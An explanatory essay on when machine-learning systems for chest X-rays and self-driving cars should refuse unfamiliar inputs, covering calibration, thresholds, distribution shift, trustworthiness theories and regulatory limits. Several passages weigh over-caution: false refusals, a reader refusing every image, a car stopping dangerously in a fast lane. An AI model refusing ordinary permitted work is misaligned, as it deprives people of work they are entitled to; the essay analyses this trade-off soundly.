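# Refusing or Erring on Unfamiliar Inputs: What Trustworthiness Requires of Machine Learning in Medical Diagnosis and Autonomous Driving

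## How a learned system answers, and what can happen when it does

Machine learning produces software whose behaviour comes from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. Hospitals use such software to read scans, and car makers use it to recognise what is on the road. In both settings, a wrong answer can injure someone. The software will also sooner or later receive an input unlike its examples, such as a disease that nobody included, an image from a new scanner, or an oddly shaped vehicle. Its makers therefore have to decide how often it must be right on ordinary inputs and what it should do with unfamiliar ones. One long-standing proposal for these is refusal, which means withholding an answer and handing the case to someone or something else. *WisdomNet* (2026) cites the computer scientist Alpaydin for the point that in medicine, passing a case to an expert may be better where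 a wrong decision could lead to improper treatment.

A program that reads chest X-rays and outputs either "clear" or "disease" is enough to show the problem, though current systems do much more. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) describes a model, trained on about 6.5 million studies, that drafts whole radiology reports.

A self-driving car runs a longer chain of programs. Perception software turns readings from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) into a list of objects, such as pedestrians and parked vans. Other software predicts where each object will move, and planning software picks a path and a speed. The X-ray reader produces one answer per picture, while the car's software produces new answers many times a second. Each answer feeds the next program, so a mistake in perception can become a mistake in steering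 without anyone checking it.

### Training and testing

The X-ray reader and the car's perception software both depend on classifiers, programs that assign an input to one class from a fixed list. Engineers usually build a classifier by supervised learning. They collect pictures, each with the right answer attached as a label. The classifier is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. A large neural network has millions or billions of them, according to *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a National Academies report by a committee of US scientists and engineers. A training algorithm runs the function on the pictures, measures how far the outputs are from the labels (the loss), and adjusts the numbers to reduce it. After many rounds, the function gives mostly right answers on the training pictures, though nobody has written down what a lung looks like.

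A good score on the training pictures proves little, since a function with that many adjustable numbers can fit them almost one by one. So engineers hold back some labelled pictures as test data and count the right answers on those. *A knee cannot have lung disease* (Wollek, Willem and colleagues, 2022) gives a typical example using CheXnet, a widely used chest X-ray classifier, and a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. Of these, 78,468 were used for training, 11,219 for choosing the best version of the model, and 22,433 for the test. No patient appeared in more than one portion, so the classifier could not get answers right by matching a patient's picture to an earlier picture of the same chest.

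The test score fairly predicts accuracy on later patients only under certain conditions, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) sets out the standard ones. The test data must be independent of the model, and the cases must be independent and identically distributed (IID), meaning that they were drawn independently from a single unchanging process. This matters because, as *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) notes, if training and test data share a source, every correlation that held in training also appears in the test. Suppose that most of the pneumonia images in a collection came from one portable machine that leaves a mark in the corner. The mark will help the classifier just as much in the test as in training, but it will no longer help at a hospital that uses a different machine.

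A test score is a reliable guide to a model's future performance only if future inputs come from the same source as the test data, and the score cannot show whether they will. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, imagine a car trained on the roads of San Francisco and then sent to Boston in winter, where it meets snow. Similar failures have happened in medicine, where models trained on images from particular MRI scanners have lost accuracy on images from other machines, according to the National Academies report. The same report says that mathematical bounds on a model's future loss rest on assumptions that do not hold in practice. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, list staying within the training distribution among the conditions for a model to generalise well, along with enough data and suitable built-in assumptions.

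An input is in-distribution if it could plausibly have come from the process that produced the training and test data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it came from some other process. The exact border is hard to draw, but some cases are clear. For the X-ray reader, an image of another adult chest from the same hospital and scanner is in-distribution, and an image of a knee is OOD.

### Why there is always an answer

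Engineers fix the list of classes before training starts, and an ordinary classifier can only output a class from that list. If the X-ray reader is given a photograph of a bicycle, it will return "clear" or "disease". This design rests on what is called the closed-set or closed-world assumption. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrates it with a model trained on cats and dogs, which in effect works as if no other classes existed.

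The last step of the calculation shows how the forced answer comes about. For each class *j* the network computes a raw score *o*<sub>*j*</sub>, which can be any number, positive or negative. Most classifiers then turn the raw scores into probabilities with the softmax function, given in *Radial Prediction Layer* (2019) as

$$p(y = j \mid x) = \frac{\exp(o_j)}{\sum_i \exp(o_i)}$$

where *x* is the input and the sum runs over all the classes. The results are always positive and always sum to one. Say that a chest X-ray gets a raw score of 5 for "disease" and 2 for "clear". Softmax makes that about 95 percent disease. Now say that a knee gets −4 and −7, low scores for both classes. The gap between the two numbers is again 3, and with two classes softmax depends on nothing but the gap, so the knee also comes out at 95 percent disease. Whatever the picture, the winning class of the two can never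 fall below 50 percent.

Adding a third class, "none of the above", would require training examples for that class too, and developers have no data that represent everything a page, a scan or a road might contain. Rudner and Toner give the example of a program that reads handwritten zip codes and is given a page with a bug splattered across it. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) made the same objection, arguing that an "other" class can cover the distractions engineers have thought of, but that nobody can train on all possible unknown objects.

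Softmax is only part of the explanation. CheXnet scores each class separately, so the scores need not sum to one, and a knee could in principle get a low score for every disease. Wollek and colleagues tested it on X-rays of hands, arms and other body parts from three public collections, using 3,860 pictures from each. The classifier labelled all of them as lung disease. It had no means of rejecting an image, but that doesn't explain why it labelled them as diseased. Wollek and colleagues suspect the cause is the training data. Every training picture showed a chest, so training never penalised the model for treating something else as one. The error could also harm other patients if a hospital sorts its queue by these scores, because a knee X-ray may move ahead of one showing a collapsed lung.

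### Confidence, calibration and thresholds

The probability that comes with an answer is called its confidence score. If a system answers "disease, 95 percent", the score is 0.95. The term is somewhat misleading. Training tunes the calculation to produce correct labels, and Rudner and Toner see no particular reason to believe that an answer with a score of 99.9 percent is more likely to be right than one with a score of 95 percent.

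The scores can be taken literally only if the system is well calibrated, meaning that its scores match how often the predicted outcomes occur. For example, of all the retina scans to which it gives an 80 percent chance of disease, 80 percent should show disease. To check calibration, testers sort the test cases into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its share of right answers. If confidence exceeds accuracy, the system is overconfident, which Valdenegro-Toro considers worse than being underconfident because it gives a false sense of security. Calibration alone does not make a system useful. If one patient in ten is ill, a program that gives every patient a 10 percent chance of disease is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it does not distinguish ill patients from healthy ones.

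Calibration, like accuracy, depends on the same-source assumption. Rudner and Toner point out that a model that looks well calibrated on its test data is not guaranteed to remain so on data that differ in some meaningful way. In a small experiment by Valdenegro-Toro, a network trained on handwritten digits was given pictures of clothing, for which no digit label could be right. Its uncertainty was mostly higher for the clothes than for the digits, but it was very low for some garments and high for some genuine but badly written digits. Low confidence can therefore hint that an input is unfamiliar, but unfamiliar inputs can also get high confidence.

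A system turns a score into an action by comparing it with a threshold that somebody has to choose. For instance, it might flag an X-ray if the disease score is 0.5 or more. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients whom the system flags, so a system that flags 80 of 100 ill patients has a sensitivity of 80 percent. Specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it leaves unflagged, so a system that leaves 855 of 900 healthy patients unflagged has a specificity of 95 percent. If the hospital lowers the threshold to 0.2, sensitivity might rise to 95 percent, with 95 of the 100 ill patients flagged, while specificity falls to 80 percent, with only 720 of the 900 healthy patients left unflagged. Moving the threshold improves one rate but worsens the other, so improving both requires a better model. The same trade-off exists in driving, where a low threshold for "pedestrian" makes the car brake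 for shadows and a high one makes it miss people.

A second threshold can determine when the system refuses to answer. For example, the system might answer only when its top score exceeds 0.9 and send every other image to a radiologist.

### Right, wrong or refused

When a system refuses, it should withhold its answer and hand over to a fallback. In a hospital the fallback may be a clinician or a repeat image, and on the road it may be a remote assistant or a safe stop. It is easy to build in the refusal and neglect the fallback. In 2018 a self-driving Uber SUV struck and killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. According to the National Academies, the perception system switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown object", which delayed braking. The software could label an object as unknown, but that label did not lead to a safe action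 in time. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes a better sequence, in which a well-calibrated uncertainty estimate prompts a car in dense fog to slow down or stop safely.

Two kinds of input and three kinds of response make six combinations.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In-distribution input** | Correct decision | Error | False refusal (proper refusal if the answer would have been wrong) |
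| **Out-of-distribution input** | Right by luck (still a missed refusal) or by generalisation | Missed refusal | Proper refusal |

An answer of "clear" from the X-ray reader is a correct decision for a healthy chest and an error for an ordinary case of pneumonia. If the reader sends the healthy chest to a radiologist when it would have got the answer right, that is a false refusal, and it takes up a few minutes of the radiologist's time. Answering "disease" for an X-ray of a knee is a missed refusal, and sending the image back to whoever filed it is a proper refusal. The car makes a false refusal if it stops on a clear road that it could have driven well, and a missed refusal if it drives at full speed through its first snowfall and skids.

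False refusals are hard to count because identifying one depends on the answer the system withheld. In a test, evaluators can have the system compute that answer anyway and compare it with the label, but in daily use the withheld answer is usually not recorded.

The lower left cell needs a qualification, because some unfamiliar inputs have no right answer on the list. *Confidence-Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) uses a classifier with three classes, pneumonia, COVID-19 and no findings, and tests it on chest X-rays that show other conditions, so any of the three answers would be wrong. The two-word reader can still be right, since "disease" is true of any ill patient. It may be right by luck, since a program that calls every unfamiliar image "disease" will be right about every unfamiliar image of a sick lung. But it may also generalise,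 applying what it learned from familiar diseases to a new one. *Deep learning for distinguishing normal versus abnormal chest radiographs* examines this possibility with a system that separates normal from abnormal chests, tested on tuberculosis and COVID-19, two diseases absent from its training. A detector for pneumonia alone might miss an unfamiliar lung disease that a detector for abnormality in general would catch.

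A single right answer on an unfamiliar input does not show whether the system generalised or was lucky. The two can be distinguished only by testing the system on many inputs of the new kind, and nobody has done that when the first such input arrives.

To be trusted, a learned system must decide correctly on the kinds of inputs it was trained and tested for, and it must refuse all others and hand those cases to a safe fallback.

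## What it means to call such a system trustworthy

Writers on machine learning use the word "trustworthy" in at least four senses. A program that sometimes declines to answer does well under some of them but gains little under others, so the case for the two-part requirement depends partly on which sense is meant.

### Reliability and knowledge

In the plainest sense, a system is trustworthy if it has a good record. This sense rests on reliabilism, the philosophical view that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually produces true beliefs. On this view, if a program correctly reads 95 percent of the scans a hospital gives it, a doctor is justified in believing its answers, however the program works.

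In *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI*, Bellotti and Zhao (2025) treat low overall error as the basic requirement. They also want the model to be well calibrated, so that users know how far to trust each prediction, and to keep working on new data, which can differ from the original data because developers sampled the wrong population or because the population has since changed.

On this account, refusal is one more way to improve the record, because withholding answers that would have been wrong lowers the error rate among the remaining answers. But a useless program can also have a good record. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, gives the example of a disease that 2 percent of patients have. A program that answers "clear" for everybody will be right 98 percent of the time, and that figure gives its makers no reason to add refusals.

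Vandenburgh therefore proposes a stricter condition, that an algorithm is trustworthy only if its users are in a position to know that its outputs are correct. In the main example, a hospital trains a Covid detector on public X-rays, with the healthy patients from one collection and the Covid patients from another. The two collections differ in how much space shows above the patient's shoulders, and the detector learns to use that difference. It does very well in tests and may do reasonably well in practice. Still, a doctor who believes a correct output is rather like someone who reads the right time off a stopped clock, because the doctor has good reason for the belief but it is true only by accident.

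Vandenburgh rules out such accidents with what philosophers call the safety condition: someone knows a thing only if the belief could not easily have been false. Each way the world might have been is at some distance *d* from the way it is. A belief based on a program's output in the actual world *w* is safe if it is also true in every world *w*′ where the program gives the same output and *d*(*w*, *w*′) < *ε*, for some small *ε*. Nobody has a formula for *d*, and comparing images pixel by pixel does not measure it. Many pixels would differ if the patient had stood a few centimetres to the left, although the world would be nearly the same. If a hacker had replaced a healthy patient's X-ray with a copy of a sick patient's, the two images would be identical, but the two situations would be far apart.

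Suppose a detector mistakes SARS for Covid. Its Covid diagnoses can be safe where SARS is very rare. In a hospital with many SARS patients, every Covid diagnosis is unsafe, even a correct one, because the patient could easily have had SARS and the detector would still have answered "Covid". If the detector declines to answer on images that might show SARS, it no longer gives wrong "Covid" answers in these nearby cases, and a doctor can again know that a "Covid" answer is correct. On the knowledge account, what a system does with unfamiliar patients therefore affects how far anyone can trust its answers about familiar ones. Vandenburgh asks for robustness only to the changes one expects to meet in deployment.

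### Commitments, and doubts about the word

In *How to be trustworthy*, the philosopher Katherine Hawley (2019) defines trustworthiness in people as avoiding unfulfilled commitments. Lewendon-Evans's review of the book, also titled *How To Be Trustworthy*, quotes the matching definition of trust, on which trusting a person to do something means believing that she has a commitment to do it and relying on her to meet it. Good intentions are not enough to make someone trustworthy. Hawley (2015), in *(Un)trustworthiness and (In)competence*, describes the "terribly nice person" who cannot say no to a request, takes on too much and then misses deadlines or does slapdash work. Such a person is untrustworthy without being dishonest, and would become more trustworthy by declining some requests. A classifier that must return a lung diagnosis for a picture of a bicycle has a similar fault by design.

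Hawley also describes the opposite vice, over-caution, in people who always hedge and never volunteer information for fear of being wrong. This is awkward for her definition, since someone who makes no commitments breaks none. An X-ray reader that refused every image would also break no commitment, but no hospital would want it. This is less of a problem if the commitment is the manufacturer's. A company that sells a reader for adult chest X-rays has declared an intended use, meaning the patients, conditions and equipment the device is for, and so has committed itself to providing useful answers on adult chest X-rays. It would break that commitment if the reader refused one ordinary chest X-ray after another, but not if it refused an X-ray of a knee.

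Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023), in *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, think that calling machines trustworthy does more harm than good. If trusting a thing means no longer checking it, then encouraging people to trust AI is negligent. If trust requires goodwill or reciprocity, as it may between people, then it doesn't apply to machines. They argue that using "trustworthy" to mean just "reliable" doesn't solve the problem, and they illustrate this with a thought experiment from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. A man called Roger sorts photographs of cubes almost perfectly but occasionally labels a cube a hippopotamus. His error rate is excellent, but one such mistake would make most people wonder whether he knows what a cube is. Similarly, a program that gets 990 of 1,000 cancer cases right does not automatically deserve more belief than an oncologist who gets 950 right, because it also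 matters what the program's ten errors are like.

Rathkopf and Heinrichs call a mistake a strange error if it results from a change in the input that people either do not notice or consider irrelevant, and if it would strike them as wildly wrong if they knew the right answer. For example, a program that chooses among hundreds of neurological diagnoses might diagnose a brain tumour as meningitis because of a pattern in the scan that people cannot make sense of. Rathkopf and Heinrichs concede that it is unclear whether a program that chooses between only two answers can make a strange error at all.

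Vandenburgh doubts that strange errors are unique to machines. A driver who mistakes a papier-mâché façade for a barn has also made a bizarre error, given what the two are made of, and what matters is how likely drivers are to meet façades. That seems right as a guide to whether a program is worth using. But strange errors limit what refusal can do. An input that causes one may look ordinary to a person, so a rule that refuses whatever looks odd to people would let it through. Even a system that refuses well will make some of these errors, so its users still need to do some checking. The two-part requirement would be the same if "trustworthy" were replaced with "fit to rely on for a stated task".

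### From average accuracy to "correct or don't know"

Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford, has argued that the field sets its programs the wrong goal. Liang, Steinhardt and Khani (2016), in *Alternative Specifications in Machine Learning*, describe the usual specification as a model with low expected test error. Write *f*(*x*) for the model's output on input *x* and *y*(*x*) for the right answer. The usual goal is then that, for inputs drawn from some process *p*,

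$$\Pr_{x \sim p}\,[\,f(x) \neq y(x)\,] \le \varepsilon$$

An error rate of 1 percent sounds good if inputs arrive at random. But an adversary will look for the 1 percent, and a program that searches for the option with the best score may be drawn there too, since a mistaken score can be the highest one. Liang and colleagues propose a specification that does not mention *p*:

$$f(x) \in \{\,y(x),\ \text{"don't know"}\,\} \quad \text{for every } x$$

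Liang told Marquart (2018), in an interview in *Transparent and Interpretable AI*, that average accuracy is "not a good interface for AI safety" and asked what anyone should do with a system that is 80 percent reliable. A user who knows that one answer in five is wrong, but not which one, can check every answer or accept the errors. If the system instead answered four cases correctly and said "don't know" on the fifth, the user would know which case to work on.

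Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016), in *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*, proved that a program can avoid wrong answers if it is allowed to say "don't know". Their example is a user who asks how many painkillers to take, for whom "don't know" is better than a serious mistake. The program answers only when every model that fits the training data gives the same answer. The guarantee holds only if the true rule is among the candidate models, and it is hard to see how anyone could check that for chest X-rays.

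The new specification is stricter than the two-part requirement because it allows no errors, even on familiar inputs. But it is also laxer, since a program that always says "don't know" satisfies it. Khani and colleagues address this by having the program answer as many inputs as it can without risking an error.

The National Academies committee reached a similar position from engineering. It compared the best image classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, which was right 97.0 percent of the time, with a common baseline for safety-critical systems, an error rate of one in a billion. Mislabelling a photograph is not the same kind of event as a system failure, so the comparison is loose, but the rates differ by a factor of thirty million. The committee does not think that existing machine learning methods can close the gap alone. It wants engineers to build systems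 that are safer than their learned parts, and for this it lists four qualities that the parts need:

- **Uncertainty quantification:** the component estimates its uncertainty for each input. Low uncertainty must guarantee high accuracy, and high uncertainty must trigger some protective measure.
- **Competence modelling:** the component detects when an input lies outside what it has learned to handle. The committee's example is an X-ray that shows a new disease.
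- **Traceability and explanation:** engineers can trace an error to the training data responsible or to use outside the intended conditions.
- **Robustness:** the component stays accurate under a known range of disturbances in the input.

Uncertainty and competence are listed separately because a program can fail to be uncertain about what it has not learned. The digit classifier in Valdenegro-Toro's experiment had very low uncertainty about some pictures of clothes, so a system needs a further way to recognise such inputs as unfamiliar. Robustness mainly serves the first half of the two-part requirement and competence modelling the second, while uncertainty estimates help with both. Traceability serves neither half, but it helps engineers find out why a system failed and repair it.

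### The argument for refusing, premise by premise

The case for the second half of the requirement has four premises.

1. Measured accuracy supports reliance only on inputs like those tested.
2. Deployment brings other inputs.
3. Users often cannot tell which inputs these are.
4. An unmarked error costs more than a refusal with a workable fallback.

So the system must mark such inputs by refusing them.

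A system's measured accuracy justifies relying on it only for inputs like those it was tested on. The National Academies committee gives an example from drone racing, where a learned controller beat the Swiss champion by half a second. After a small change to the track, human champions easily outflew it.

Many machine learning researchers would conclude that the drone needed more varied training, and would say the same of systems that read X-rays or drive cars. In Frueh's (2025) article *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, George Pappas, who chaired the committee, describes a clash of design philosophies. Safety engineers restrict the domain until they can reach the performance they need, whereas machine learning researchers want a model that generalises across all environments. If they succeed, the model will have little reason to refuse an input.

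Recent work on foundation models, large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to particular tasks, gives this objection some force. *Enabling Ultra-Fast Cardiovascular Imaging Across Heterogeneous Clinical Environments* (2025) presents a model that reconstructs heart images from incomplete scans. Without retraining, it did better than the four methods it was compared with at four imaging centres that had contributed no training data. In *nnFoundation* (2026), outside institutions tested pretrained models for three-dimensional scans on their own data. These did better than models trained from scratch, most clearly where data were scarce.

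Driving researchers report similar gains. *FROST-Drive* (Dong, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) built a driving system using the vision component of a model trained on images and text, without retraining that component on driving data. The system generalised better than one with heavy retraining. *Dash2Sim* (2026) uses dashcam videos of road works in 17 cities. Tuning a driving model on data from Los Angeles alone improved its predictions in 15 of the other 16 cities.

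These results show that models can handle a growing range of inputs, but not that the range is unlimited. The heart model produces images, not diagnoses. The institutions that tested *nnFoundation* trained the models further on local data, so their results show that such models adapt easily, but not how they handle unfamiliar scans without that extra training. Other studies found clear failures. *How Well Do Segmentation Foundation Models Generalize* (2026) tested five foundation models that outline structures in medical scans. On CT, which shows anatomy, one of them beat a model built specially for the task. On PET, which shows tissue activity, all five did worse than the specialised model in both groups of patients. In driving, *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (October 2026) finds that current foundation models "degrade sharply in new domains", where different signs,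 rules and driving habits disrupt their planning.

A more basic reply is that all the evidence that a model generalises comes from tests. *See Less, Drive Better* (2026) describes a driving model trained only on rural roads, in dry summer weather and by day, and then tested in conditions outside that range. A good result would justify relying on the model in those conditions and others like them, as the premise allows. Broader training and testing widen the range of familiar inputs, but a system still needs some way to behave when an input falls outside that range.

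Deployment exposes a system to unfamiliar inputs. The safety engineers in Pappas's contrast could object that a company can avoid this by restricting the system's use. It can sell the X-ray reader only for adult chest X-rays from approved scanners, or let the car drive itself only on motorways, in daylight and good weather.

Restriction helps, but something has to enforce it. The National Academies committee points out that a car limited to daylight and good weather ideally needs a detector for fog and failing light, so that it can refuse to operate in them. This is already a form of refusal, and the detector may make mistakes. A restriction also cannot keep out everything new. An unknown kind of vehicle can turn up on a permitted motorway in sunshine, and a new disease can appear in an adult chest on an approved scanner. The mix of cases can change as well. When a system developed at a university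 hospital moves to one that treats mostly military veterans, for example, conditions that were rare in training can become common.

**Users often cannot tell which inputs these are.** The knee image is the obvious counterexample, because a radiologist who opens the file sees at once, without a detector, that it is not a chest. Vandenburgh also allows that keeping a human in the loop can reduce the harm from mistakes that obviously rest on the wrong features. Where a competent person looks at every input before anything happens and the problem is easy to see, the premise is false and automatic refusal adds little.

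But often nobody is looking at the input. A hospital that uses the program to sort its queue runs it before a radiologist opens the files, and a passenger in a driverless car may be asleep. Even someone who looks may miss the problem. The hospital with the Covid detector had normal-looking X-rays and excellent test results, and no hint that the program was using the space above the shoulders. Strange errors, by definition, involve changes in the input that people miss or dismiss. These cases are enough to support the premise, which is qualified by "often".

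**An unmarked error costs more than a refusal with a workable fallback.** Whether this is true depends on the fallback. Let *p* be the chance that the system's answer is wrong and *q* the chance that the fallback gets the case wrong. Let *C* be the cost of a wrong decision and *h* the cost of handing over, including delay and staff time. Answering then has an expected cost of *pC* and refusing one of *qC* + *h*, so refusal is better when

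$$(p - q)\,C > h$$

Suppose a wrong diagnosis causes 100 units of harm and handing a case to a radiologist causes 5. On unfamiliar images, the program is wrong 40 percent of the time and the radiologist 10 percent. Refusing then causes 15 units of harm on average, and answering causes 40. In a remote clinic where the patient waits weeks for a radiologist, the handover might cause 50 units, raising the average harm from refusing to 60. If there is no radiologist and the fallback is a guess by someone no better than the program, refusing never reduces the average harm. Likewise, a car that stops in a fast lane because it does not recognise something may create a worse danger than the one it avoided.

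The objection is correct, and the premise already allows for it by specifying a "workable" fallback. Where none exists, the argument gives no reason to refuse, and the question becomes whether anyone should use the system there at all. A car can also respond in milder ways than a full stop. The National Academies committee imagines a car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead. The car can slow down and move closer, which may make the object recognisable, and at night it can turn up its headlights. If the object is of an unknown kind and looks able to move, the car should leave it a very wide margin.

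Even if all four premises are accepted, the conclusion goes slightly too far. The premises show that the system should mark unfamiliar inputs, but refusing to answer is only one way to do that. A program that reads X-rays could print "disease" with a warning that the image is unlike its training data. This may be better than a refusal for a radiologist who reads the warning and has time to act on it, because it adds information. It works poorly when another program acts on the answer, as in the Uber car in Tempe, unless that program is designed to respond to the warning. The argument also does not show that designers can build a system that marks the right inputs, and the committee warns that novelty detection is never perfect.

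### The rival criterion: net outcomes

Someone could accept everything so far and still object that all that matters is whether patients and road users come to less harm with the system than with human doctors and drivers. On this view, a car that kills fewer people per mile than human drivers do should be on the road, even if it never refuses anything. Rathkopf and Heinrichs give a reason to take this objection seriously. Banning models that make strange errors, they note, would probably exclude some accurate models in favour of less accurate ones, which is hard to justify where accuracy does more for patients.

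A hypothetical hospital shows how a system can meet one of the two criteria without meeting the other. The hospital takes 10,000 chest X-rays a year, 9,900 familiar and 100 unfamiliar. Radiologists working alone make 100 harmful mistakes a year. Reader A answers every image. Reader B refuses all the unfamiliar images and sends them to radiologists, who do as well on them as they do when working alone. The hospital has decided in advance to accept an error rate of 1 percent on familiar images.

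| | Mistakes on 9,900 familiar images | Mistakes on 100 unfamiliar images | Total | Fewer mistakes than radiologists? | Meets the two-part requirement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Radiologists alone** | 90 | 10 | 100 | | |
| **Reader A** | 30 | 40 | 70 | Yes | No |
| **Reader B** | 99 | 10 | 109 | No | Yes |

Reader A prevents 30 harmful mistakes a year, and a hospital that rejected it because it never refuses would have to explain that decision to the affected patients. Reader B meets the two-part requirement but leaves patients slightly worse off than before. The requirement allows this because its standard for familiar inputs can be set below human performance, which a sensible version would rule out.

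The net-outcome criterion also has a weakness, because the total number of mistakes depends on the mix of inputs. Suppose that a new disease spreads and the number of unfamiliar images rises from 100 to 200 in 10,000, while all the error rates stay the same. Reader A now makes about 110 mistakes and the radiologists about 109, so Reader A has lost its advantage. Measured outcomes, like measured accuracy, justify relying on a system only while the inputs remain similar to those in the measurement. Thomas Dietterich, another member of the committee, makes a related point in Frueh's article. He says that machine learning researchers have generally focused on average accuracy, while people who build safety-critical systems worry about the worst case.

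The hospital could also add refusal to Reader A. If the program sent exactly the 100 unfamiliar images to radiologists, the total would fall from 70 mistakes to 40. A real detector would also send some familiar images, and each of these would raise the expected total, because radiologists make three times as many mistakes on familiar images as Reader A does. The total would be about 46 if radiologists received 1,000 familiar images, and would return to 70 if they received 4,950, half of all the familiar images. On these figures, which leave out the cost of the radiologists' time, even a fairly inaccurate detector would reduce the number of harmful mistakes.

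## Where the familiar inputs end

The hospital with Reader A could send its 100 unfamiliar images to radiologists only because the example specified which images were unfamiliar. In a real hospital, someone has to decide what counts as unfamiliar, and statisticians, manufacturers and engineers define it differently.

### Four kinds of shift

Let *p*(*x*, *y*) be the process that produced the training and test data, where *x* is an input and *y* is its right answer. It can be factored in two ways:

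$$p(x, y) = p(y \mid x)\,p(x) = p(x \mid y)\,p(y)$$

Here *p*(*x*) describes which inputs occur and how often, and *p*(*y* | *x*) describes how likely each answer is to be right for a given input. The same process can also be described by *p*(*y*), which is how common each answer is, and *p*(*x* | *y*), which is what inputs with that answer look like. A shift is a difference between this process and the one the system encounters after deployment. The first three rows of the table follow *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), and the last follows *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field.

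| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Medical example | Driving example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Covariate shift** | $p(x)$ | $p(y \mid x)$ | A new scanner produces grainier images | A car trained on daytime images drives at night |
| **Label shift** | $p(y)$ | $p(x \mid y)$ | Pneumonia becomes more common but looks the same | A car moves to a city with many more cyclists |
| **Concept shift** | $p(y \mid x)$ | $p(x)$ | Radiologists change their rule for calling a nodule suspicious | A round "50" sign means kilometres per hour in France and miles per hour in Britain |
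| **Semantic shift** | The set of classes | Possibly everything about the old classes | A disease absent from the training data | A type of vehicle absent from the training data |

Researchers agree less on the names of these shifts than on the formulas. Hodge and colleagues classify label shift and concept shift as types of semantic shift, while *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) uses "concept/semantic shift" for the appearance of new classes. A claim that a detector catches semantic shift therefore needs checking, because its developers may have tested it only on new classes, which Yang and colleagues describe as the field's mainstream concern.

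Refusing unfamiliar inputs does not help with every shift in the data. Suppose a program that reads X-rays has a sensitivity and specificity of 90 percent, and half the patients in its test data had pneumonia. In that test, 90 percent of the patients it flagged were ill. A screening clinic then uses it on a population in which 1 in 100 people has pneumonia. Among 1,000 people, the program flags 9 of the 10 who are ill and 99 of the 990 who are healthy, so only about 8 percent of its flags are right, even though no single image looks unfamiliar. The clinic should recalibrate the scores for the lower rate of disease instead of refusing images. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) warns that this remedy assumes nothing else has shifted, and that a change in the images can affect a program's outputs in much the same way as a change in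 the disease's prevalence.

Pure concept shift is worse, because the inputs look the same as before and no check for unfamiliar inputs can detect it. *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Calibration of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) notes that this rarely happens with images, where a change of meaning usually brings some change of appearance. In Britain, for example, the traffic around the "50" sign also keeps to the left. But when a hospital adopts a new grading rule, the images do not change. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) reports no clear solution for such cases and suggests that experts may have to relabel some of the data.

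### From processes to single inputs

These definitions compare two processes, but a program that refuses inputs has to judge one picture at a time. So far, an in-distribution input has meant one that could plausibly have come from the original process, which depends largely on how "plausibly" is interpreted.

The line between familiar and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs can be blurred. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened test photographs of animals and vehicles in steps. Their network labelled 93.7 percent of the original pictures correctly, then 80.4, 55.2 and 37.9 percent as the brightness rose, and it is hard to say at which step the pictures became OOD. The paper also cites a finding that new images almost never lie between the training images in the mathematical sense, so even ordinary test images require a network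 to extrapolate. The line is clearer for new classes, since a picture of a dinosaur is plainly OOD for a network that has no dinosaur class.

Yang and colleagues distinguish OOD inputs from outliers. An OOD input differs from the training data, whatever else arrives with it, while an outlier differs markedly from most of the other items in a collection that is available as a whole. If a hospital replaces its scanner and stores a thousand new images, all of them may be OOD for the X-ray reader, although perhaps none is an outlier among the thousand. A patient whose heart lies on the right side of the chest is an outlier in almost any collection, but may well have come from the same process as everyone else.

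"Out-of-sample" causes a similar confusion. In statistics it describes data not used to fit the model. The 22,433 X-rays held back to test CheXnet were out-of-sample but also in-distribution. When people say that a system should refuse out-of-sample inputs, they mean OOD inputs, since a system that refused all out-of-sample data would refuse every new patient's scan.

### The limits that makers declare

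Makers of cars and medical devices also state in writing where their systems are meant to work. For cars, this is called the operational design domain (ODD). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines it as the conditions under which an automated driving system is "specifically designed to function". These can include limits on place, weather and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of road or traffic. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's *AVSC Best Practice for Describing an Operational Design Domain* (2020) states that the manufacturer defines the ODD. Under the EU rules, the manufacturer describes the ODD when applying for approval, and the authorities then assess the system.

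The closest equivalent in medicine is a device's intended use. *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), in the US Code of Federal Regulations, bases this on the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the label. Advertising, the product's design and how the firm distributes it can be evidence of that intent. According to FDA Law Blog's *Proposed Changes to the Device Intended Use Regulation* (2017), the Food and Drug Administration first determines the intended use when it reviews a new device, and typically relies on the maker's submission, especially the draft label.

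In both fields, the maker proposes the limits of a system's intended use and a public authority reviews them. The fields differ in how they handle use outside those limits. A car maker applying for EU approval must explain how the system stays safe when conditions exceed its operational design domain (ODD). A doctor, however, can run software intended for adult chest X-rays on a child's X-ray. Under the US rule, the firm's knowledge that doctors do this does not by itself create a new intended use. The software will still process the image unless the hospital or the software itself checks the patient's age.

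A declared limit can also be too wide to help. In the specification described in iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles*, a car at level 5, the highest level of automation, has an unlimited operational design domain (ODD), so it could never refuse to drive because it had left that domain.

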